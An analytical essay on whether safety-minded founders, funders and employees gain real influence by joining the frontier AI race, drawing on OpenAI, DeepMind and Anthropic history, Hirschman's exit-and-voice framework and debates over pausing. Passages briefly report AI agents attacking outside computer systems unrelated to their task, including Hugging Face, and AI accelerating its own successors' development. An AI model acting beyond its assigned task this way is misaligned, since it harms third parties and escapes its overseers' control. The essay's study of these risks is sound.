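# Does joining a dangerous technology race give safety-minded actors real influence?

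## The question, and what would count as influence

Many of the people who develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) believe that it could cause a catastrophe, and some entered the field for that reason. They founded AI companies, funded them, sat on their boards or took jobs in them. They gave much the same reason, which was that somebody will build this technology, so careful people had better be among the builders. A safety-minded actor is a person, funder or company that says it takes part in AI development mainly to reduce the dangers. The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few companies able to build them. People disagree about whether a place at the frontier gives such an actor any real influence over what happens. People outside AI have faced the same problem, including the physicists who joined the atomic bomb project and the pension funds that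 own shares in companies they disapprove of.

Suppose a researcher thinks that machines able to do most intellectual work might escape human control. If she refuses to help build them, a large field loses one person, and if the others carry on, the machines arrive at nearly the same date, built by people who worry less. If she joins, she may be able to change how the work is done, but she also contributes her skill, her reputation and perhaps her money to the thing she fears.

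The case for joining depends heavily on the premise that the technology is coming anyway. That is nearly true for one junior researcher, who is a tiny part of the field. It is much less obvious for a founder with a billion dollars and a dozen of the field's best scientists. When several founders reason this way, each one's entry helps convince the others that the technology is coming anyway.

### The sequence of foundings

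Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, as Hassabis recalls on DeepMind's website. Legg told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had worried well before then about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks. In 2011 he ranked AI first among the century's dangers, narrowly ahead of an engineered pathogen. It was hard to find people to work on the danger. DeepMind made its first safety hire around 2013, a man who would only come part-time because he feared that dropping his work on making systems more capable would hurt his career. Google bought the company in 2014.

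OpenAI began partly as a counterweight to Google. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought almost certainly not, in which case "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", and a month later he added that safety should be a first-class requirement. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released largely through Musk's later lawsuit. Musk mainly feared DeepMind. He wrote in February 2016 that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. A decade later he told a jury that AI "could kill us all" and, Fortune (2026) reported, said that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder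 Larry Page had once called him a "specieist".

OpenAI (2015) announced its existence on 11 December as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. Its founders wrote that the damage human-level AI might do "if built or used incorrectly" was as hard to imagine as the benefit. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release that day, which said they wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The text on OpenAI's site now reads "as possible". In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the court papers, warned Musk that giving AI away openly could increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered that the company could become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that openness helped with recruitment in the meantime.

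Anthropic followed in 2021. Its founders had left OpenAI, where, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), members of the team had worked out scaling laws (the regular improvement of AI models as developers add computing power and data) and led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model. A major reason they gave for starting the company was that some safety research needs frontier systems, since the most serious problems might only appear in models near human level. They also acknowledged that research with a safety motive could hasten the arrival of dangerous technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written of the "basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". His answer, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), was that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and of the societies that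 govern it. Musk, who had just lost a lawsuit against Altman and is hardly a neutral witness, gave a less lofty reason for the founders' departure. In an interview summarised in The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he said that they left because they had lost trust in Altman.

Musk founded another competitor, xAI, in 2023. He and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and Hagy (2023) wrote in Fortune that this shared fear was why they were racing each other to build a superintelligence that humans could control. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started a company called Safe Superintelligence.

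So fear of one AI developer repeatedly led people to found another. Musk now says that his attempt to offset Google, and the later split that produced Anthropic, sped up the race he had hoped to slow.

What founders intended is poor evidence of what they achieved, and their stated motives need careful reading. The 2015 emails contain real worry about safety, and also a good deal about pay, hiring and beating DeepMind. Musk wrote of the founding announcement, which talked about benefiting humanity, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." The language may still have been sincere, since a lab that meant it would also have found it useful for hiring. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) argues that the founding principles have since given way to an arms race for market share.

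### Exit, voice, loyalty and entry

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard vocabulary for this kind of choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation that people belong to or buy from gets worse, they can leave by resigning, selling shares or boycotting, which he called exit. Or they can use voice, trying to change the organisation from within through argument, votes, board seats or internal protest. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* notes that exit ends a person's complicity and may also send a signal that leads the group to change. Someone can therefore have good reason to resign even if resigning will change nothing. Voice is often harder and more stressful than exit.

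Loyalty, for Hirschman, is the attachment that keeps a member from leaving at the first disappointment, and so gives voice time to work. It has to have a limit. Leaders can safely ignore a member who will never go, and Hirschman's point was that voice gains force from a credible threat of exit. A rough inequality shows the logic. Let *L* be the loss to the organisation if the member leaves, *p* the probability, in the leaders' eyes, that she will leave if they refuse her, and *c* the cost of what she asks. Leaders who look only to the organisation's interest give way when

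*p* × *L* > *c*.

A scarce researcher with a rival's offer in hand scores high on both *p* and *L*, but she may still lose if she asks for something expensive, such as a year's delay to the main product. On the morning of OpenAI's launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to the whole team, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The risk of exit had an immediate effect on pay, but this example doesn't show whether it can also make a company more cautious.

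Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman observed that the members who care most about quality tend to leave first, so those who remain are the least likely to complain. According to *Taking Voice Seriously*, a scholarly essay that looks back on Hirschman's book after fifty years, leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily, and also when members cannot leave at all, because people without an exit organise. Leaders respond less when leaving is possible but difficult. An AI employee whose wealth is tied to company shares that she cannot yet sell is probably in that position.

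Hirschman's scheme starts with someone who is already a member or a customer. Most of the AI founders were neither, or had just stopped being one, so what they did needs its own term. Entry means founding or funding a new competitor, which adds capacity to the race as well as a voice in it. A dissatisfied customer who switches brands doesn't change the number of producers, whereas Anthropic's founders left one frontier company and started another.

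### Four ways of joining

People who speak of "joining the race" run together four positions that differ in power and in what they contribute.

Founding a company gives the most control over how it behaves, at least until investors and customers gain a say. It also adds the most to the race, by bringing in a new team, new capital and another rival for the others to watch.

A funder has the most leverage before handing over the money. Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and later accused its leaders of turning to money-making behind his back. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury took two hours to decide he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The case did not settle whether OpenAI had broken faith with him.

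A board member adds little capacity but has a formal vote and lends their name. In November 2015, according to an email OpenAI has published, Altman planned for the bylaws to require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The researchers' employment contracts were to refer to this rule.

An employee has no vote, but she has daily contact with the work, knowledge that outsiders lack, and whatever bargaining power comes from being hard to replace. In return the company gets her labour and, if she works on safety, can also say that it employs people to work on safety.

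One person can hold several of these positions at once. Musk was a co-founder, donor and co-chair of OpenAI, and by his own account he still failed to keep it on the course he wanted.

### Three tests of real influence

A safety-minded actor can attend every important meeting, receive courteous replies and see its phrases appear in company documents without changing any decision. Because access is easy to mistake for influence, a claim of real influence should pass three tests.

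1. The outcome changed. A model came out later, a safeguard went in, a contract lapsed. Promises and new committees do not count until they alter a decision.
2. It would not have changed anyway. Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened with the actor present and what would have happened without it. If the company was going to act for commercial or legal reasons, the actor's share is small or nil.
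3. The change cost the organisation something, whether revenue, time, a lead over rivals or freedom of action.

The cost requirement exists because organisations readily agree to do what they already wanted to do. Take reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Anthropic defends it as genuine safety research while acknowledging that it also generates economic value, which is why others dispute the label. A technique that makes a product both safer and easier to sell may be good for the world, but its adoption is little evidence of what a company would do when safety and revenue conflict. The requirement can miss real influence, though, because an employee who truly persuades her superiors changes what they want, and they may then feel no sacrifice.

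Altman's board-consent clause passes none of the tests as it stands, because a veto counts only once it has stopped something. Anthropic's handling of its first model is a harder case. The company trained an early Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to release it only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. That decision changed an outcome and plausibly lost the company a commercial head start. But Claude would not have existed without Anthropic, so the delay postponed the company's own contribution to the race. It did not by itself make the world safer than it would have been had the company never existed. Amodei invites that comparison when he writes that Anthropic could reduce the overall risk relative to its absence.

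Nobody can observe what would have happened if an actor had stayed out of the race. When asked about DeepMind's net effect on safety and capabilities, Legg said he found it hard to judge. He thought the company had sped up capabilities, but added that good ideas are often "in the air" and that many of the advances would have come before long anyway. He may well be right, but if rivals would soon have made DeepMind's breakthroughs, somebody might soon have done its safety work too. An actor that says others would have made its technical advances but not its safety contributions should explain why.

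### Five quantities to weigh

Influence over one decision does not settle whether joining was worthwhile. Five things go into that larger sum:

- the actor's own conduct, or how the company that it runs, funds, governs or works for trains, tests and releases its systems;
- rivals' conduct, where Amodei claims a "race to the top", in which competition for staff, customers and reputation pushes other companies to match good practice;
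- public policy, meaning the laws and international agreements that the actor helps to bring about or to block;
- acceleration, which is any shortening of the time until more dangerous systems exist;
- legitimacy, the public and political acceptance of an activity as proper, which a respected participant can lend to it.

These kinds of influence have no common unit, and they are not independent of one another. Amodei himself concedes the most awkward link, which is that a company can do more to push its rivals toward better practices when it leads, but leading also accelerates the field. Legg believes that DeepMind, by keeping a safety group and publishing its work for years, gave some credibility to the study of AGI safety when AGI itself was a fringe term. That legitimacy could also extend to the project of building AGI.

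The five also occur at different times. A new frontier company adds capacity from the day it hires its first team, and it lends its reputation about as early. Much of the influence that would justify this would come later, if the company held back a profitable model or supported a law that hurt its business. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Until it faces such a choice, outsiders have to estimate how far to trust that promise, while the company's models are already competing.

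## The case for building at the frontier in order to steer

The case for joining the race has at least five premises, and any of them could fail while the others held.

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not safety-minded actors take part.
2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends on how its builders go about it.
3. Some of the research that would make it safe requires frontier models.
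4. Governments listen to a leading AI company.
5. A leading company's safety practices spread to its rivals.

If somebody will build AI anyway, the reason for refusing to help is weaker, but that isn't a reason to help. So the case for building it has to rest on what a careful builder can do that an outsider can't.

Dario Amodei has defended all five premises in print. The most candid spoken defence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in early 2025. He gave it that July in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder, and he told Wiblin that he was "not exactly a neutral party".

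### Whether the others would stop

Many people who worry about AI see the race as a coordination problem in which every company would like to slow down, but none dares to while the others go fast. If they are right, a company that races is contributing to a harm because everyone else is, and the decent thing to do is to stop and press for an agreement.

Karnofsky disagrees. He said that too many of the people building AI do not believe in the danger, or would accept it for a chance at the most successful business of all time. If Anthropic pulled out, they would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. Even if everyone in the world who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, he expected only "a slight slowing down". He would welcome that, but he thought the loss of careful people would do more harm. He was not persuaded by the rule "act as you would want people like you to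 act" either, because the people who would carry on are not like him and would not be following his example.

Wiblin objected that this had not always been so. In 2019 the serious contenders were OpenAI and DeepMind, Anthropic joined them in 2021, and the leaders of all three were anxious about what they were building. Karnofsky granted that a mass withdrawal ten years earlier would have slowed AI development more, though still moderately, and he doubted that anyone would have used the time well. The claim that AI was coming anyway was therefore weakest when people used it to justify starting OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has grown stronger partly because they started those companies.

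Karnofsky also said he would have "egg on my face" if the other leaders secretly wished to slow down, and that he would be astonished if Elon Musk did. In September 2026 Amodei publicly called for a slower pace, and Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Musk and Sam Altman both responded favourably. Praising a rival's essay did not commit them to slowing down, so this is only weak evidence against Karnofsky's view. Karpf himself rejects the premise outright. He thinks nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable.

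Amodei (2026) gave a further reason why abstention would fail in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay Karpf was answering. He wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". This argument is harder to rebut because an agreement among American companies would no longer be enough.

### Whether care makes a difference

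If the technology is coming anyway, careful builders help only if their care changes the outcome. Amodei argued in November 2026 that it does. He wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that people were mistaken when they used to talk about AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on what safeguards the developer installs and how it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something seems wrong. Carefully built systems may also be among the best defences against carelessly built ones.

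Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify his strategy. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he has doubts about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If even the most careful company falls well short of what superintelligence requires, raising the others to its standard does too little good to justify a faster race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so in his view good choices in the United States probably can't get the risk that low without an international agreement.

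Anthropic was less confident in 2023. *Core views on AI safety* described a range of possible worlds. At the optimistic end, existing techniques are largely sufficient to make advanced AI safe. In the middle, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it, and the company expected its work to matter most in this case. At the pessimistic end, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, "and so we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". When readers asked online how likely each case was, an Anthropic employee replied that opinion inside the company averaged out to a roughly even spread, and that a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic case would be "absolutely terrifying".

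Anthropic also had a plan for a pessimistic world, in which safety techniques could not prevent disaster. It would gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could stop the development of dangerous systems. Joining could therefore still help even if care fails. People working at the frontier should be the first to find out, and others might believe them because they would be speaking against their own commercial interest. Anthropic acknowledged a weakness in this plan, which is that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. Its employee wrote that the first goal was to be able to recognise a pessimistic world.

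### Why the research needs frontier models

*Core views* gave several reasons for doing safety research on the largest models, besides the possibility that the most serious problems will appear only near human level. Some safety methods do not work on small models. Anthropic's examples were constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers using a written set of principles, and debate, in which models argue opposing sides in front of a judge. Researchers also need to see how a method behaves as models grow, because they are worried about future systems. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from studying them.

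Anthropic acknowledged the risk of hastening dangerous technology, but argued that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier, slowing research the company thought vital. It also argued that research only helps if somebody puts it into real products quickly, and that building a company that can do so takes practice.

One reader of *Core views* was not convinced that progress on safety has to wait for larger models, and thought that even if it did, this would be a reason not to build them yet. If abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and nobody can say when or why, a prudent company would stop making models larger and work out what had changed between the last two generations. It should build bigger ones only after showing that it could understand and control the systems it already had.

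Amodei's later writing complicates this premise. He argued in September 2026 that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of the models of that time (how far they pursue what their makers intend) was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he wrote, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right about the earlier models, they were of little direct use for alignment research, and the best reason for being at the frontier in 2023 was that it kept Anthropic there for 2026. In the same essay, he commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they can check its safety practices and help assess how it trains its models. To the extent that this works, outsiders can do some frontier safety work without owning a frontier company, though they still depend on one giving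 them access.

### A hearing from governments

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that charities have an advantage in lobbying because officials see them as neutral. A company in the industry has a different advantage because it can tell politicians how a rule would affect the economy and powerful businesses, which they often want to know.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) described how Anthropic had used its position at the frontier. In 2023 and 2024, the company could not tell what form the dangers would take, and it feared that detailed rules would create paperwork and miss the real risks. So it backed laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei says it helped pass such laws in California, New York and Illinois. In June 2026 he went much further, arguing that governments should require technical testing and audits of frontier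 models, as they do for aircraft, and block or reverse the release of any model that fails.

Even opponents of Anthropic's strategy accept part of this case. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, by the pseudonymous CA23 (2026), calls the strategy deeply flawed but lists commercial success among the arguments for it, as "extremely useful for policy influence". Ivan Vendrov, a former employee, recalls that Anthropic's policy staff explicitly aimed to become the American government's most trusted adviser on AI. *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026) describes this aim critically, as a bid for a large share of state power by people who believe they do not want power.

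Amodei's account also leaves some doubt about what persuaded officials. He attributes their new openness to evidence that had become "undeniable", above all the discovery that models such as Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview posed serious risks to computer security. The company's standing may have helped it explain the danger, but governments took notice because models had shown a dangerous capability, and Anthropic had built one of those models.

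### The race to the top, step by step

Making one company's models safe does little if four others are careless. Wiblin suggested to Karnofsky that the most reckless frontier company might determine the outcome for everyone. Karnofsky agreed that this was "totally true if there's no exporting", meaning that Anthropic has to get other companies to adopt its practices, either directly or through regulation. Much of the case therefore depends on whether those practices spread.

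In November 2026, Amodei described three ways for Anthropic to influence the industry. It publishes its safety techniques, which other companies can adopt. It also publishes detailed analyses of risk, which help the public and governments oversee the industry better. The third way, which he explained most fully, is competition for staff. Anthropic becomes known for some responsible practice, which he calls X, and candidates with several job offers choose Anthropic partly because of it. Amodei asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He wrote that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always "become much more interested in X". Customers or the press sometimes have a similar effect. He compared the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it needs no agreement and much of it happens without comment.

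This mechanism is at least specific enough to check. A rival that loses a scarce researcher learns why, and matching the practice does it less harm than continuing to lose people. But the evidence so far is Amodei's own recollection, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates cite the practice only to get the job, because they know Anthropic hires for cultural fit. The rival would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. The mechanism should also work better for practices that candidates can see and care about than for tedious internal precautions.

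Karnofsky puts more weight on reducing the cost of safety measures. The part of working at Anthropic that interests him most is taking an idea for reducing risk, finding all the ways it breaks, and refining it until a competitor could adopt it without falling behind. He compared this to solar power, which needed subsidised research before it could compete with coal. He thinks Anthropic can bear the extra cost of safety, often called the safety tax, because many of its best people joined in order to take it on. He counts constitutional AI and reinforcement learning from human feedback among the methods that have spread widely, but acknowledges the complaint that they spread because they make products more useful.

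He does not think every company has to follow. If the developers with most of the resources take reasonable precautions, he expects their systems to contain the reckless ones, much as police usually contain criminals who obey fewer rules. He added that this could fail, and he did not know whether Anthropic would still be a frontier company in a few years.

### From near the front to the front

In the 2023 discussion of *Core views*, a reader reported hearing from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to stay near the front of the field to keep its research relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. The report is second-hand, but it fits Anthropic's statement that it mostly didn't publish research that makes models more capable. In September 2026, Karpf wrote that Amodei's company was winning.

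Amodei says the race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes that leading gives a company more influence but also accelerates the field, and adds in a footnote that a company can still exert this influence from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz argues from the footnote that if a company can do this from second place, the case for being first has to rest on something else.

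Karnofsky, speaking for himself, called it legitimate to race to build AI before others in order to do more good with it than they would. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, would prefer a global pause, but wants a plan in case the world fails to agree on one. Under that plan, the companies that take alignment seriously would get as far ahead as possible, then pause together for as long as their lead lasted. They would use nearly superintelligent models for alignment research during the pause and release the result just before reckless rivals caught up. This is the strongest argument for being first, but it depends on having a lead and being willing to give it up. CA23 believes that Anthropic is following a plan of this kind, and expects its lead to be less than a month.

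The 2026 essays move some way towards giving up time. Amodei says two things changed his mind about pace. Since about the summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building its successors, which is the beginning of recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. In November he proposed a law with speed limits on AI-driven AI research, and as "a first small step" he promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it to improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared this to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

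### What evidence would refute the premises

All five premises are empirical, although some turn on what would have happened otherwise.

The claim that others would carry on regardless would be wrong if a leading company stopped and its rivals slowed down too. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a test in which one company halts its capabilities research on terms it sets itself, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. The result would be useful to Karnofsky. He would stop if a model able to do unlimited harm showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he said, his decision would depend on whether a pause would bring regulation or influence other companies, or would only get the company laughed at.

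The belief that care controls risk would be hard to defend if careful companies had failures as bad as those of careless ones, or if safety methods kept breaking down as models grew. Amodei reports that Anthropic has had incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe. His view predicts that difference in severity, but a handful of incidents can't establish it. In the pessimistic scenario that *Core views* describes, the decisive evidence would arrive when it was nearly too late to use.

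The research argument for founding a company would be much weaker if researchers with small models or outside access produced the methods that frontier companies came to rely on. Testing the claim about governments requires comparing what Anthropic asked for with what officials did, especially where the request would have cost the company money. That claim would fail if governments acted only after accidents, or took the company's advice only when it asked for little.

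A dated record of what each company adopted and why would help show whether safety practices spread between companies. The evidence would be convincing if a rival adopted a costly measure that no law required, and did so because Anthropic had. If rivals copied only measures that also helped them sell, or if Anthropic's standards fell towards theirs, the race to the top would not be working as Amodei claims.

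Evidence of this kind would not address the objection that it is wrong to help build a machine that might kill everyone, whatever good the builder does along the way. Karnofsky knows that many people consider his job inherently unethical. He replies that the race is not a coordination problem, but this addresses only those who object because they think it is one.

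## The case for staying out, or leaving and pressing from outside

Anyone who believes that a machine might kill everybody has an obvious reason not to help build it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that those who carry on need "a damn good reason". Alexander coined the label SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", for a view he opposes. By his definition, careful companies must stop even if their rivals don't, worried employees should quit even if they work on safety, and a worried country should restrict AI even if others keep racing.

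Few people hold the view in such a pure form, and Mowshowitz himself thinks extreme versions could do harm. The milder position is that people who stay out withhold their labour, money and good name from the race, and remain free to press for a slowdown.

The main reply is that somebody less careful will take her place. Anthropic made this argument in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. It said that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry (*‘They’re playing with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic*, The Straits Times, 2026). Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, that monitoring and delay are expensive, so a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the laggards would catch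 up, and everyone would then take more risks.

A rough inequality shows what the reply assumes. Let *r* be the share of an actor's contribution that others would supply if she stayed out, and *A* the harm that her contribution would do by speeding up the race if nobody else would have supplied it. Let *C* be the good she does inside by being more careful than her replacement, and *P* the good she could do from outside. Staying out is better when

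(1 − *r*) × *A* + *P* > *C*.

People who give the replacement reply think *r* is close to 1 and *P* is close to 0. The left side would then be close to zero, so even a little extra care would justify joining.

### The duty to change the circumstances

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, concedes more to the people building it than most critics do. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he describes their excuse: they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He is unsure whether that makes it moral to build a technology that threatens everyone, or whether being paid billions changes the answer. He is confident that anyone who takes the job also takes on the even greater responsibility of doing everything possible to "change the circumstances".

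The builders say they have no choice, but necessity doesn't excuse people who could have avoided the situation. A captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm can't blame the storm if he passed a safe harbour to sail into it. A company that really thought it was trapped in the race would put its money and reputation into ending it. It would also tell the public plainly how frightened it was, because people can't help anyone escape a trap they don't know about.

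Soares thinks Anthropic falls short, citing a television interview in September. Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei talked instead about a researcher who had just resigned, insisted that the man's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, and came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". The researcher rejected that reading of his views almost immediately. In January, Amodei (2026) had called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a description that discourages attempts to change it. He has since tried to change the circumstances by asking for a slower pace and proposing a law to enforce one, but this is well short of everything in his power.

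The replacement reply doesn't answer this argument, because Soares isn't asking the company to give up its place. The more firmly its leaders insist that the race compels them, the more they should be willing to sacrifice to end it. They can answer that staying in front gives them the power to do that, but a company can always say that it needs to be a little stronger first. Zarkesh, who left Anthropic last summer, describes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) being disturbed by how hard it seemed to be to justify any decision that risked falling behind.

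### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, the researcher Amodei brought up, resigned on 8 September 2026, aged 27, and announced it in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. His job was to make models more capable, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

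Coxon also tried to explain why people who fear the technology keep building it. He wrote that many at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". In his view, anyone who means to solve alignment quickly ought to be extraordinarily confident that no better course exists.

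He was fairly hopeful about an alternative. He thought the summer's attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face had made it more feasible for American labs to agree on a slower pace, but that preventing a global race would be harder and might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

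Coxon claimed that no company can develop AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors, though he expected the pressure to lead to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. He gave up money by leaving two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI.

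Some of those who stayed agreed with Coxon in public. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low, but said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. According to paddo's (2026) blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, even Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and the thread had 169 million views after five days.

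The resignation may have prompted Amodei's call for a slower pace, which he published within the week. But he gave reasons that went back to the summer, and more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had already signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, thought Amodei's call inadequate. The resignation also set off a hostile reaction. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a campaign against former employees and others who warn about AI. He reports that industry insiders and political groups amplified the campaign, and that its arguments gained ground with politicians and even in the White House.

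Coxon was probably easy to replace as a builder, so his absence will have slowed Anthropic very little. The replacement reply is right about that, but it leaves out what he could do from outside, where he got a hearing that few pretraining researchers get. Mowshowitz thinks quitting loudly obviously works. It may work less well the twentieth time, because much of the attention came from the novelty of such a departure from the company with the most cautious reputation. And Hubinger and Marks could support his account with authority only because they still worked there. If every worried employee had already quit, as SURA in its pure form requires, nobody with current access could have confirmed what he said.

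### Who can afford to stay at the frontier

Another argument for staying out is that investors favour companies that put profit first, whatever their founders and staff believe. Training a frontier model takes so much money and computing power that only large technology companies and very large investors can supply them, and they expect a return. If a company warns its backers that it may spend billions on a model and then shelve it for altruistic reasons, a prudent backer would rather fund a rival that gives no such warning. The company then loses the computing power it needs and falls behind. After a few rounds of this, the companies left at the frontier all behave like profit-maximisers.

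This can happen without anyone being corrupt. Safety and profit often favor the same choices, since customers want reliable products that follow instructions. They conflict when being first is worth a great deal, and when a government proposes rules that would bind the company. Anthropic's record on rules is mixed. It backed disclosure laws in several states, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that a leaked federal bill the company had drafted was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

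The argument goes too far if it means these companies have no freedom. Anthropic held back its first model, and Mowshowitz credits it with doing things he greatly appreciates at "substantial cost". Decker's account of leads and market power suggests that a company has this freedom when it earns more than it needs to keep its backers, because it can spend the surplus on caution. That surplus may not survive a stock-market listing, since shareholders who buy at a high price will want growth. Anthropic filed for a listing in June, at a valuation that Nolan reported could approach $2 trillion.

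If the structural argument is mostly right, the replacement reply loses much of its force, because careful and careless founders end up running similar companies, and leaving the field to the careless ones does little extra harm. In the inequality, *C* shrinks towards zero, leaving the capacity that a new company adds to the race. The argument is much weaker against technical safety research, which companies want anyway because it makes their products better. An alignment researcher could accept the whole argument and still have good reason to stay, whereas someone who joined to write the company's policy proposals would have more reason to reconsider.

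### The founders' earlier record

Some critics within the AI safety movement criticize what Anthropic's founders did before the company existed. They call the founders "moderate accelerationists", meaning people who talked about safety but chose actions that sped up AI.

Much of the evidence comes from the journalist Karen Hao's reporting on OpenAI, where Amodei co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. Larger language models could worsen the dangers OpenAI had warned about when it presented GPT-2, so Amodei concluded that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible and delay the release to gain a lead. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer. Until then, researchers had considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. In January 2020, four of Anthropic's future founders published the scaling laws, which any competitor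 could read. The critics also hold reinforcement learning from human feedback against them because of its commercial value.

Safety researchers carried some of this from company to company. Geoffrey Irving left OpenAI's safety staff for DeepMind in October 2019. Hao reports that he soon circulated a memo there on the benefits of scaling language models. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into them. Amodei's race to the top relies on companies learning from each other, but they also learn from each other how to build stronger models.

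The replacement reply looks weakest here. Google's leaders did not combine their scattered language-model efforts until ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022, and Chinese companies began spending heavily only after that. The critics guess that OpenAI brought such a product forward by at least a few years, though Google had invented the transformer, the design these models use. Sutskever and Altman also wanted scale as much as Amodei did. Still, few others were ready to bet on it in 2019, so *r* was probably well below 1.

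By 2026 several companies were pursuing rapid scaling with enormous budgets, so this history is poor evidence that Anthropic could slow the race by stopping now. It is more relevant to how far to trust the founders' judgement, because they treated rapid scaling as inevitable at a time when it depended heavily on them.

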